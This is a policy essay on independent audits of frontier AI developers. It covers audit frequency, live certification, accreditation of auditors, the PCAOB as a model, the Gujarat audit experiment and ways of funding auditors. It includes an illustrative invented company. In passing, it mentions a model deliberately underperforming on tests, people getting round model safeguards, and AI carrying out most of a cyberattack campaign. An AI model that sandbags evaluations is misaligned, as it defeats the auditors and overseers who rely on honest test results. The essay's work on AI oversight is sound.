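The models' abilities are also changing quickly. METR measures them by the length of task a model can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows roughly tenfold during the one-year life of a certificate and roughly triples during the average six-month wait for a new rule to apply.

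The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which implies growth of 8 to 13 times a year. The task lengths were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time. A rule that set its limit at a particular task length would therefore have a weaker basis than one that required new tests every few months.

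The figures describe successive models, mostly on software tasks, so they don't mean that a certified model becomes ten times as capable after its audit. But the developer will probably replace that model within the year, and a test that was demanding in January may be too easy by December. Krywko similarly argues in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluation methods are evolving more slowly than the systems they test. More frequent audits would help much less if the auditor kept using last year's tests.

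Even a system that stays the same can become more dangerous as people find new uses for it. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which reported in August 2025 that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. A summer assessment of that risk would have been out of date by the end of autumn.

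### Three rhythms of review

Brundage and colleagues would review each part of a company about as often as it changes:

- Once or twice a year, the auditor would examine governance, safety culture, security and the procedures for approving releases and handling incidents.
- A training run, a new release or a serious incident would trigger a review of its own.
- Software would continuously check what can change from day to day, such as the model's behaviour, its settings and how people use it. It would alert the auditor if the system went outside the limits in its certificate.

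The staleness table shows why this makes sense. If the power to stop a release changes hands once every two years, a yearly audit correctly identifies who holds it 79% of the time. For filters and tools that change twice a month, a yearly audit is correct only 4% of the time, and even a monthly one is wrong more than half the time.

Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for internal audit, in which a company's own auditors report to its board. Their findings go out of date just as independent auditors' findings do. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering ways round its safeguards, and that findings about governance last longest. They suggest half-yearly or quarterly audits only for the riskiest areas or after a serious incident, and note that such frequent audits are rarely documented even in high-risk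 industries.

One reason not to audit too often is that each audit takes engineers and safety staff away from their usual safety work to give interviews, find documents and report on repairs. Money is probably a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit at their lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so four a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. An audit at the next level costs $1 million or more and takes months, so quarterly audits at that level might run almost continuously.

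Reviews triggered by events can lag behind the changes they cover. Gomez and colleagues give six to eight weeks for a rapid review that provides limited assurance. Suppose a developer makes six material changes a year, puts each into use immediately, and gets a review of each that takes seven weeks. At a random moment, there is only about a 45% chance that the auditor has finished reviewing every change. The auditor could prevent this lag by finishing each review before release, but the developer would then have to wait, while competitors that skipped the audit would not.

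Brundage and colleagues also propose "live certification". Each certificate would name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would automatically lose its full status until someone reviewed the change. Aviation has a comparable rule, under which an organisation that no longer meets the terms of its approval must apply to amend that approval.

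An automatic downgrade is harder for a developer to negotiate away than a warning sent at the auditor's discretion. But a hospital can't switch off its diagnostic software every time a certificate is under review. If certificates spend half the year under review, as they would in the seven-week example, buyers will learn to ignore the notice.

The definition of a material change therefore matters, and experts haven't agreed on one. Financial auditors can use an amount of money as the threshold, but there is no accepted equivalent for a change in what a model can do. ForHumanity's test refers to a system's scope, nature, context and purpose, so people could disagree about whether a more capable model that does the same job has materially changed. Brundage and colleagues want the certificate to define the threshold in advance and companies to tell auditors about coming changes. A developer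 could still fail to report a change, so somebody also has to check that the model in use is the one the auditor examined.

Automated monitoring would catch some undeclared changes and spare staff from answering the same requests repeatedly. It is the least mature part of the plan. Gomez and colleagues point out that it requires substantial investment and specialised skills, that it handles large amounts of sensitive data, and that someone has to audit the monitoring software too. A developer that controlled the software could switch off its alerts.

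### What repetition adds

A repeat audit can find a fault that earlier audits missed. Suppose each audit independently has a 30% chance of finding a given fault. The chance that three audits all miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 66%.

This calculation assumes that the audits are independent, which they may not be. If every auditor uses the same written virology exam, they will all miss whatever the exam misses. If half of all faults are undetectable by the usual methods, and an audit has a 60% chance of finding each of the rest, one audit still finds 30% of the faults on average, but three find only 47%, and no number of audits will find more than half. In the extreme case, where an audit always finds the same 30% of faults and always misses the others, repeating the audit finds no new faults.

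The results of the first audit alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart. An auditor could learn more by bringing in a team that uses different methods, or by planting faults to see which ones the usual tests miss. Changing auditors helps only if the new firm uses different tests.

The 66% figure also holds only if the fault stays in place. A weak release process may persist for years, so auditors would have three chances to notice it in three yearly audits. A flaw in a model that the developer replaces after four months will probably be gone before the second audit. Even a persistent fault may have done its damage by the third audit, two years after the first.

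Besides finding more faults, an auditor that returns can compare this year's list of models with last year's, check whether the developer kept its promises, and notice a gradual decline. For example, anyone who reads both of METR's reviews on automated research at Anthropic can see how the company's models are changing.

Frequent audits also produce more mistakes. If each audit has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a compliant company, a company audited four times a year has about a 19% chance of at least one wrongful failure that year. This is a good reason to let developers correct factual errors before the verdict.

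A developer can also exploit repeated audits. Suppose an auditor detects a serious fault 90% of the time. A developer that undergoes three independent audits without fixing the fault has a 27% chance of passing at least one. If the failures are confidential, buyers will see only the certificate. Carrier's original demand that failures be made public would have made this much harder, and regulators could achieve the same by requiring auditors to register every audit before it starts.

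Predictable dates are another weakness. Deaths at American hospitals fell slightly during surprise inspections, but the improvement disappeared after the inspectors left. If AI developers react in the same way, a yearly audit with a known date may mainly improve their conduct in the weeks around it. Under ForHumanity's rules the developer starts the process, so it can choose a quiet month. Occasional visits at random times would give developers a reason to keep their records in order all year.

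### Eighteen months at an invented developer

Fenwick, an invented company that sells an AI assistant to hospitals, seeks a certificate under ForHumanity's rules. The criteria include the illustrative rule from the previous section, which requires a developer to test every model version before anyone outside the development team uses it.

- **4 January 2027:** Fenwick signs a contract for an audit of the assistant. It leaves out a coding tool that only its own engineers use.
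- **19 March:** The auditor reports that staff outside the development team used two of 31 model versions before anyone had tested them. It issues a letter of non-compliance. The law doesn't require publication, so the hospitals hear nothing.
- **April and May:** A separate advisory firm helps Fenwick change its release software to block any version without a complete test record.
- **1 July:** Fenwick passes a new audit and receives a certificate that is valid until 30 June 2028.
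- **16 August:** Fenwick connects the assistant to the hospitals' ordering systems, so that it can order blood tests. Fenwick decides that this isn't a significant change and doesn't tell the auditor.
- **20 September:** ForHumanity adopts a rule that an outside organisation SHALL repeat some of the tests. Fenwick has until its next annual audit to comply.
- **15 November:** Fenwick's monitoring shows more errors than the agreed limit. The auditor sends a warning with a 30-day deadline and tells Fenwick to bring the error rate back under the limit.
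- **10 December:** Fenwick reverses a recent change to the assistant's settings. The error rate falls, and the certificate stays in force.
- **7 February 2028:** Fenwick replaces the underlying model. It accepts that this is a significant change and asks for an updated certification, but the hospitals start using the new model the same day.
- **27 March:** The auditor finishes its review of the new model. It has also discovered the connection to the ordering systems, which has been running for seven months. It could withdraw the certificate, but it chooses to send a second warning. Fenwick tests the connection and adds it to the diagram.
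- **30 June:** Fenwick passes its annual audit, which includes the outside tests that became compulsory in September.

The July 2027 certificate was meant to last a year, but it described the assistant accurately for only 46 days. For the next seven months, hospitals relied on it while the assistant ordered blood tests that no auditor had considered.

Under the approach Brundage and colleagues propose, automated monitoring could have revealed the new connection in August, and the auditor could have reviewed the new model around the time of its release. Fenwick could also have repaired its release software before the first report came out. The hospitals would then have received a favourable report a few months earlier, but they would have learned about the two untested versions only if the auditor chose to include them in the report. A company-wide audit would also have covered the coding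 tool that Fenwick left out in January.

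## Who approves and inspects the auditors

Fenwick's auditor learned about the link to the hospitals' ordering systems seven months late, then sent a warning, although it could have withdrawn the certificate. The hospitals can't tell whether the warning was sound judgement or a favour to a paying client. They need somebody to check that auditors are competent before an audit starts, and to review their work afterwards.

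### Certified, licensed and accredited

An audit firm can be licensed and accredited, and its auditors can be certified. These are three separate approvals, and ForHumanity's scheme uses all of them.

Audit firms decide whether to certify an AI system, but ForHumanity certifies the individual auditors. A candidate takes an online course on the basics of independent audits and at least one on a particular set of rules, such as the EU's AI Act or New York City's requirement for bias audits of hiring software. Each recorded class comes with a quiz, and candidates who score 70% on the quizzes can sit a supervised, closed-book exam. Those who pass have to keep up with changes in the law and follow a code of ethics. ForHumanity has suggested that it might one day require degrees and apprenticeships, but under the 2023 manual a person can qualify without having worked on an audit. The certificate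 therefore shows that an auditor knows the rules, but is little evidence that they could find a training run that a developer had hidden.

A licence is a contract that lets a business use ForHumanity's criteria commercially. Software companies and training providers can also hold one, but a firm must have certified auditors on staff to issue certificates to developers.

A national body outside ForHumanity, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, accredits audit firms by checking that they have the skills and money to do the work. Whether a firm needs accreditation depends on the country.

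A regulator may also have to approve the criteria. For ForHumanity's British data-protection scheme, that regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office, whose approval was still pending according to the 2023 manual. It is unclear how many people and firms have qualified since then, whether any regulator has approved the criteria, or whether any developer has earned a certificate.

Approval of an auditor is easy to confuse with approval of a product. EmployJoy.ai, which is building a hiring platform, announced in *Wells Ye Earns Prestigious ForHumanity Certified AI Auditor Designation* (2025) that its founder had become a certified auditor, and that this would help the company build a fair product. The certificate only shows that the founder passed the exams, but a job applicant could easily conclude that the platform had passed an audit.

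### ForHumanity inspects the firms whose fees support it

ForHumanity trains auditors, examines them, licenses their employers and inspects their work, and it charges for much of this. Its first courses, launched in January 2022, were free, but candidates paid for the exams. Licensed firms owe it fees once their clients have paid them, and those fees help maintain the scheme. If ForHumanity found that its busiest licensee had been passing developers that should have failed, suspending the firm would cost ForHumanity income and raise doubts about the auditors it had trained.

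The licence terms are the same for every firm and not negotiable, so a large firm can't bargain for gentler treatment. Firms must periodically hand over audit reports and working papers (the auditor's notes and evidence). ForHumanity chooses which ones to inspect, so a firm can't offer only its best work.

Other terms are weaker than they look. The licence bans a firm from advising and auditing the same client only within a 12-month period, so a firm could design a developer's controls and audit them a couple of years later. Advisers and auditors also may not refer clients to each other "excessively", but the manual sets no numerical limit, so two firms could make many referrals without clearly breaking the rule.

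These rules restrain the audit firms. The main safeguard against ForHumanity's own conflict of interest is that the national accreditation body reviews both ForHumanity and the auditors. This is the right kind of check because the body doesn't depend on licence fees. But where a country doesn't require accreditation, ForHumanity may be the only inspector. Where a country does, ForHumanity offers to help the accreditation body work out its procedures, and a body that learned the subject from ForHumanity may struggle to notice ForHumanity's mistakes. Publishing every inspection would help, as would charging each firm a flat fee regardless of how many audits it sells.

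### AVERI's accreditation programme and "auditor of auditors"

For frontier audits, Brundage and colleagues want the organisations that already evaluate AI to set up an accreditation programme. To be accredited, individuals would have to show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity or information security. Organisations would qualify based on their accredited staff and internal quality checks, and governments might require audits by accredited organisations for some purposes, such as when they buy AI.

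People without accreditation could still take limited roles, such as technical analysis. Brundage and colleagues particularly hope to recruit university researchers, many of whom have the technical skills and would benefit from the extra income. For example, a virologist could test a model's abilities in virology without learning how to audit a company's board.

The weakness is that existing evaluators would decide who may compete with them. They might honestly believe that good auditors resemble them, and so write requirements few others could meet.

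Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", backed by a government's authority. It would write standards for auditors, subject to final government approval, then inspect their work, fine them for serious violations and withdraw accreditation. To judge an audit, it might ask a different auditor to repeat the work with the same access. It would sit outside the civil service so that it could pay more than the government does and compete for specialists. Similar bodies oversee American stockbrokers and the electricity grid, but the main model for the proposal is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

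### How the PCAOB works

The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation. According to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, most of its money comes from an annual fee on listed companies and brokers, not from the firms it inspects. The SEC has to approve its budget. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board has set the 2027 budget at $350 million.

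A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company. Its inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. They examine parts of selected audits instead of repeating whole ones. Their most serious kind of finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence. The PCAOB (2026) points out in its reports that the accounts may still have been accurate. An AI auditor would make a comparable mistake if it approved a developer's safety tests without looking at the results, even if the developer had run every test properly.

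The law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on each inspection of a listed company's auditor. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the firm sees a draft before publication and has 30 days to challenge it with the board. Once the board issues the final report, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review the findings. Both stages are confidential, so the public doesn't learn which findings the inspectors first proposed.

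The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, and can end a firm's business with listed companies by revoking its registration. It took 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). It has since set up five specialised enforcement units. In November 2026 it warned 97 delinquent firms that they were about to lose their registration, according to the PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates*.

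### What the inspectors have found

In 2025 the PCAOB examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms and found serious deficiencies in 23% of them. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the rates for different kinds of firm:

| Audit firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four in the US | 20% | 8% |
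| Six US members of global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

More than twenty years after Congress created the PCAOB, its inspectors find that nearly a quarter of the audits they examine lack enough evidence. Inspectors don't choose audits purely at random, so the rate for all audits may be different. These failures occur even though accountants have detailed rules and decades of practice, which AI auditors lack. Smaller accounting firms also do worse than the largest ones, and many AI auditors are small.

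The improvement is hard to interpret. The Big Four's rate of deficient audits was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It then fell to 20%, and later to 8%. Ernst & Young improved most, from 18 deficient audits out of 64 to three out of 64. The firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

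The CLS Blue Sky Blog post estimates the odds that Ernst & Young's improvement was due to chance at about one in 6,000, and suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings. The four firms' reports for 2024 all have the same date, but those for 2025 are spread over nine weeks, which could mean that some firms had challenged their draft reports. The post acknowledges that this is speculation.

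I think the 2020 figure weakens part of this argument, since a rate of 8% is less surprising for firms that were at 12% five years earlier. But the largest firms' rate more than doubled and then fell by more than two-thirds within those five years. Either the quality of their audits changed that much, or the inspectors' strictness changed. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, says the board is still working out what caused the latest results. Until it does, nobody can safely treat the rate as a measure of the auditors alone.

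An AI counterpart would also have very few audits to inspect. Suppose auditors complete ten frontier audits a year, and 23% of such audits have serious deficiencies. An inspector who examined all ten would find no deficient audit in about 7% of years. If the rate were 8%, that would happen in about 43% of years. Telling good auditors from mediocre ones by counting deficient audits could therefore take many years, and by then both the auditors and the models would have changed.

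It would make more sense to examine a few audits closely, including by repeating them. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lowest assurance level, repeating two of the ten would cost between $600,000 and $1.2 million. That is reasonable by the PCAOB's standards. Its estimated spending in 2025 was about $376 million, or roughly $480,000 for each audit it examined, although the money also paid for writing rules and punishing firms.

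The PCAOB plans to shift its focus from deficiencies in particular audits to each firm's overall system of quality control, including its culture and how it monitors its own work. Logothetis argues that this will show whether a firm consistently produces good audits. Accountants have long experience of which controls matter, but the same shift would be premature for AI audits, because nobody knows yet which procedures produce a good one.

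### Attempts to abolish the PCAOB

In 2025 the House Financial Services Committee voted 30–22, along party lines, to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, according to CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB* (2025). The full House passed the plan as part of a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled against including it. Daniel Goelzer, a founding member of the board, said the provision was "more about policy than about the budget", according to Accounting Today's *Senate Parliamentarian rejects PCAOB provision in tax bill*. The PCAOB survived because of a procedural ruling, and its opponents can try again with an ordinary bill.

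The SEC has kept the PCAOB but replaced all but one of its board members and approved a 2026 budget 9.4% smaller than the previous year's. It also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%, CFO Dive reported. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the PCAOB's mission crucial and said the lower pay was closer to "the ethos of public service". In August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). A few weeks earlier, a large law firm had advised that there had "never been a better time" to challenge the inspectors' findings.

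Brundage and colleagues chose the PCAOB as a model for AVERI's proposal partly because such a body can pay more than the government, but the SEC cut the pay of the PCAOB's leaders in a single budget decision. Some political control is reasonable, since a body that can put firms out of business should answer to somebody. But the PCAOB depends on the SEC alone for its budget and board, so it can be only as strict as the SEC allows.

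Brundage and colleagues anticipate some of this. They would fund the new body from several sources, let several governments appoint and remove its board members, and give many of the seats to people from outside the AI and audit industries. This would make it harder for any one government to weaken the body. It might also make decisions harder to reach, and a government could refuse to show classified evidence to a board that other governments had helped to appoint. A simpler protection is to set the body's income by a formula in law, which would remove one of the means of control that the SEC has used.

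### How to start without experienced auditors

When the PCAOB began, accountants had been auditing listed companies for most of a century. An overseer of AI audits would have much less experience to draw on. To accredit auditors, it needs a standard to judge them by and experienced people to apply it. Standard-writers learn what to require by seeing which audits succeed and which fail, and auditors gain experience by doing audits.

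An experience requirement that sounds modest can exclude nearly everyone. Suppose each lead auditor must already have worked on five frontier audits, and ten such audits take place each year, with six people on each. With 60 places a year, no more than 12 people a year could qualify, and nobody would be qualified to lead the first audits.

International standards bodies have started with management systems, the part of the work that auditors already understand. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation controls its work. An earlier standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes what one for AI should contain. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify such systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI. National accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to decide which certifiers are competent.

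Auditors have certified management systems for quality and information security for decades, so accreditation bodies know how to assess this kind of work. But an audit firm could meet ISO/IEC 42006 without being able to tell whether a model was deliberately underperforming on a test. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Such a certificate is evidence that a company manages its AI work in an orderly way, but it provides little information about how dangerous the company's models are.

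The British government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, from September 2025, considered certifying individual professionals, certifying methods and accrediting firms. It found professional certification the most promising, but concluded that the field needed some groundwork first. The government therefore planned to bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, and then a description of the skills the work requires. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. This is a cautious beginning, and a voluntary code won't keep out a bad auditor. An earlier government study counted about 524 firms selling some kind of AI assurance in Britain, but firms that can examine a frontier developer are scarce.

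Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has a baseline standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose who did an assessment, what they examined, how the developer limited their access and what they may not publish. Meeting the standard doesn't prove that an evaluator is any good. But evaluators can follow it immediately, since they only have to disclose facts they already know, and readers can see when a developer has withheld something.

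Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent reviews of these assessments, with public results at least every quarter. The reviewers would count the available auditors, check whether reports meet AEF-1, and measure how often auditors agree. These reviews seem to me the most useful early step, because they would produce the evidence a later accreditation body needs to set sensible requirements.

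### Strict entry and the shortage of auditors

Strict entry requirements would keep out the lenient auditors that developers might otherwise prefer, but they would also make the auditors who get in harder to punish, because few others could replace them. The Big Four audit about 80% of the American stock market by value, so the PCAOB could hardly revoke the registration of one of them without leaving hundreds of companies without an auditor. If only three organisations were accredited to audit frontier developers, suspending one might stop a third of the audits, so the overseer would be tempted to excuse even serious failures.

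Legal risk could shrink the supply of auditors further. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who have far less money than developers, will refuse to audit the most dangerous systems for fear of lawsuits, including from developers angry about an honest report. They suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, while ensuring that someone remains liable if people are hurt. Legislators could also encourage auditors to seek accreditation by making it a condition of this protection.

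An overseer can require independence, secure handling of secrets and honest disclosure from the first day, because none of these depends on unsettled science. Technical skill is harder to judge, so it would be better to accredit people provisionally, let newcomers work under them, and have another team repeat some of the early audits. The lead auditor should also sign the report personally. Brundage and colleagues note that this practice has improved results in financial auditing.

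Provisional rules tend to last because firms accredited under easy requirements have an incentive to defend them. Each provisional accreditation should therefore expire after a year or two, so that the firm has to requalify under requirements that reflect what the overseer has learned.

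## Who pays the auditor and how it stays independent

In most industries, the company under audit pays the auditor, chooses the auditor, and can choose a different one next year. Critics of this auditee-pays model argue that it corrupts audits. The claim is hard to test because outsiders rarely know what an honest audit would have found, but four economists devised a way to do so in the Indian state of Gujarat.

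### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to file an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the factory's air and wastewater, and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper, since audit teams had to requalify every two years and the regulator could strike off a firm for filing false reports.

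Auditors and factories told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories that disclosed what they had paid under the usual system reported an average of 24,000 rupees. But an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 factories, and they chose about half of them at random to come under new rules:

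1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

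The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took measurements at some of these factories, so the researchers could check the accuracy of the auditors' reports in both groups.

Under the usual system, auditors often reported false readings. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of factories as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

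The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the factories that weren't paying them, so better auditors volunteering for the scheme can't explain the change. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors put 39% of factories just below the particle limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

The factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories. Part of that gap comes from a few extreme readings at the other factories, and capping those readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for these factories, so they had the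 most to fear from an honest report. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

### What carries over to AI

The same firms behaved differently under different rules, which is the most useful result for AI. An accreditation body that tries to admit only honest auditors may therefore still not get honest audits, because auditors' honesty depends partly on who can reward them.

We can't tell from the experiment which of the four changes caused the improvement. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor on a generous flat fee might pocket the extra money if nobody checked its readings. If the factory could still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't test them separately. An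 AI scheme that paid auditors from a central fund and changed nothing else would copy only part of what worked in Gujarat.

Re-measurement is the hardest part to copy in AI audits. A second laboratory can check a wastewater reading ten days later and compare the results. A second AI auditor could rerun a test on the same version of a model, or look again for releases without a test record, but would struggle to re-measure whether a safety officer felt free to stop a release. Nobody can pay a bonus for correctly estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a bonus for agreeing with a second team might lead auditors to give conventional answers.

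Random assignment would also be weaker for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and, in the trial's first year, 42 audit firms, while frontier AI has a handful of developers and not many more groups able to examine them. A factory visit took a day, but an auditor may need months to understand a developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors must first learn a client's books.

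The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. The regulator also punished the worst offenders, and honest audits of AI developers would probably change less if nobody acted on them.

### Enron and the credit-rating agencies

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its true finances. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron on top of its audit fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen saw signs of fraud and looked away to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The case illustrates the danger of an auditor wanting to please its client, but it is weak evidence that consulting fees were the cause, because Andersen also had a reason to please Enron in order to keep the audit.

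Credit ratings provide better evidence. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower (the "issuer") often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. One would expect this pattern if fees influenced ratings, although the study was not a randomized experiment.

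Griffin and Tang studied a single agency that rated bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Since the agency already had people who could see the risk, better training would not fix a similar problem among AI auditors.

In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge issuers up front. This stops an issuer from paying only for a rating it likes, but the issuer can still take its next bond to a different agency.

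### Six ways to pay

| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Main advantage | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Usually the developer | Needs no new law or institution | Lenient auditors win more work |
| Companies that license a seal | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | Supports the body that maintains the criteria | Income rises with the number of passes |
| Donors | The non-profit decides what to examine, if the developer agrees | The auditor needs no fee from the developer | Donations are unpredictable, and donors have interests too |
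| All developers, through a levy | A neutral body | No developer can reward its own auditor | Whoever controls the fund controls the auditors |
| The state | A public agency | Can come with legal powers to demand evidence | Politicians can cut the budget |
| Insurers | The insurer | An insurer that underestimates the risk loses money | The insurer's losses stop at the policy limit |

The best argument for letting the developer pay is that this arrangement can start immediately. It also puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. Brundage and colleagues would at least forbid payment that depends on the result, but they acknowledge that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left in the year, payment by the developer is still the default in the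 FRONTIER Act and similar state schemes.

In 2019, ForHumanity planned to license its seal to companies that had passed an audit. Because companies would pay only after passing, the licensor would earn more when more of them passed. Suppose 100 companies apply and a seal costs $50,000 a year. If 60 pass, the licensor earns $3 million a year. If it relaxes the criteria so that 90 pass, it earns $4.5 million.

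ForHumanity's 2023 manual is better than the earlier version because it doesn't make the licence fees that audit firms owe conditional on a pass. ForHumanity still earns more when firms sell more audits, and a developer that expects to fail may not buy one. Charging every applicant the same fee in advance would remove the financial reward for passing any one applicant, but not the incentive to attract applicants.

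**Donations.** AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 of the $13 million it wanted to pay for 14 staff and two years of work, Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Its funders include the philanthropic organisations Halcyon Futures and Coefficient Giving, Fathom, the investor Geoff Ralston, the AI Underwriting Company, and non-executive employees of frontier developers.

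AVERI accepts credits for using developers' models but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview. Brundage says Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered such credits. The credits are useful for testing models, but a developer can stop providing them.

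Two of the donors have a stake in the spread of audits, though no obvious reason to want lenient ones. The AI Underwriting Company writes standards that auditors could check, and Fathom promotes laws that would license private verifiers. A think tank with these donors might be slow to conclude that audits don't work.

Scale is the larger problem. If AVERI spent the whole $7.5 million on audits, it could pay for 12 to 25 at the lowest assurance level, or about seven at the next. Donors would then have to give the same amount again to fund another round.

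Some organisations combine several kinds of funding. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gets most of its money from grants and donations, but its *Our Funding* page says that it also has contracts with government agencies and with AI companies such as Google. Having several funders makes it easier to survive losing one. For an auditor, however, a contract with a developer would bring back the conflict of interest that the donations were supposed to avoid.

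### A levy on developers

A levy makes developers cover the cost of audits, but no developer pays its own auditor. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Leading companies might contribute 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each at 2025 levels. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to the average audit fee of a large American company in the S&P 500.

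Even a much smaller levy could pay for thorough audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at either of their two highest assurance levels might cost several million dollars a year. If ten developers each paid $3 million a year, the fund would receive $30 million annually. Koivula and Tlaie put the leading companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion each, so $3 million would be less than 0.02% of any one company's capital spending.

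A flat charge would be harder on small developers. A company with $50 million in annual revenue would pay 6% of it if the charge were $3 million, so a levy proportional to revenue or investment would be fairer.

The strongest objection is that an auditor that gets all its income from one fund has to please whoever runs the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the first money, and an independent non-profit to run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. But if contributions are voluntary, a developer that resents a harsh audit can stop contributing, and the fund's managers will know that. A compulsory levy at a rate fixed in law would make that threat much weaker.

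There is little precedent for paying auditors this way. American listed companies pay a compulsory fee to fund the PCAOB, which inspects auditors, but they still hire the auditors themselves. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

### The state and the insurers

A government could also pay from general taxation. Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI, at £66 million, more than twice the $30 million in the example. A public agency doesn't need to win a developer's next contract, but politicians may cut its budget if an audit embarrasses them or a favoured company. The SEC's cut to the pay of the PCAOB's leaders shows how quickly this can happen, even to a body that doesn't rely on taxes.

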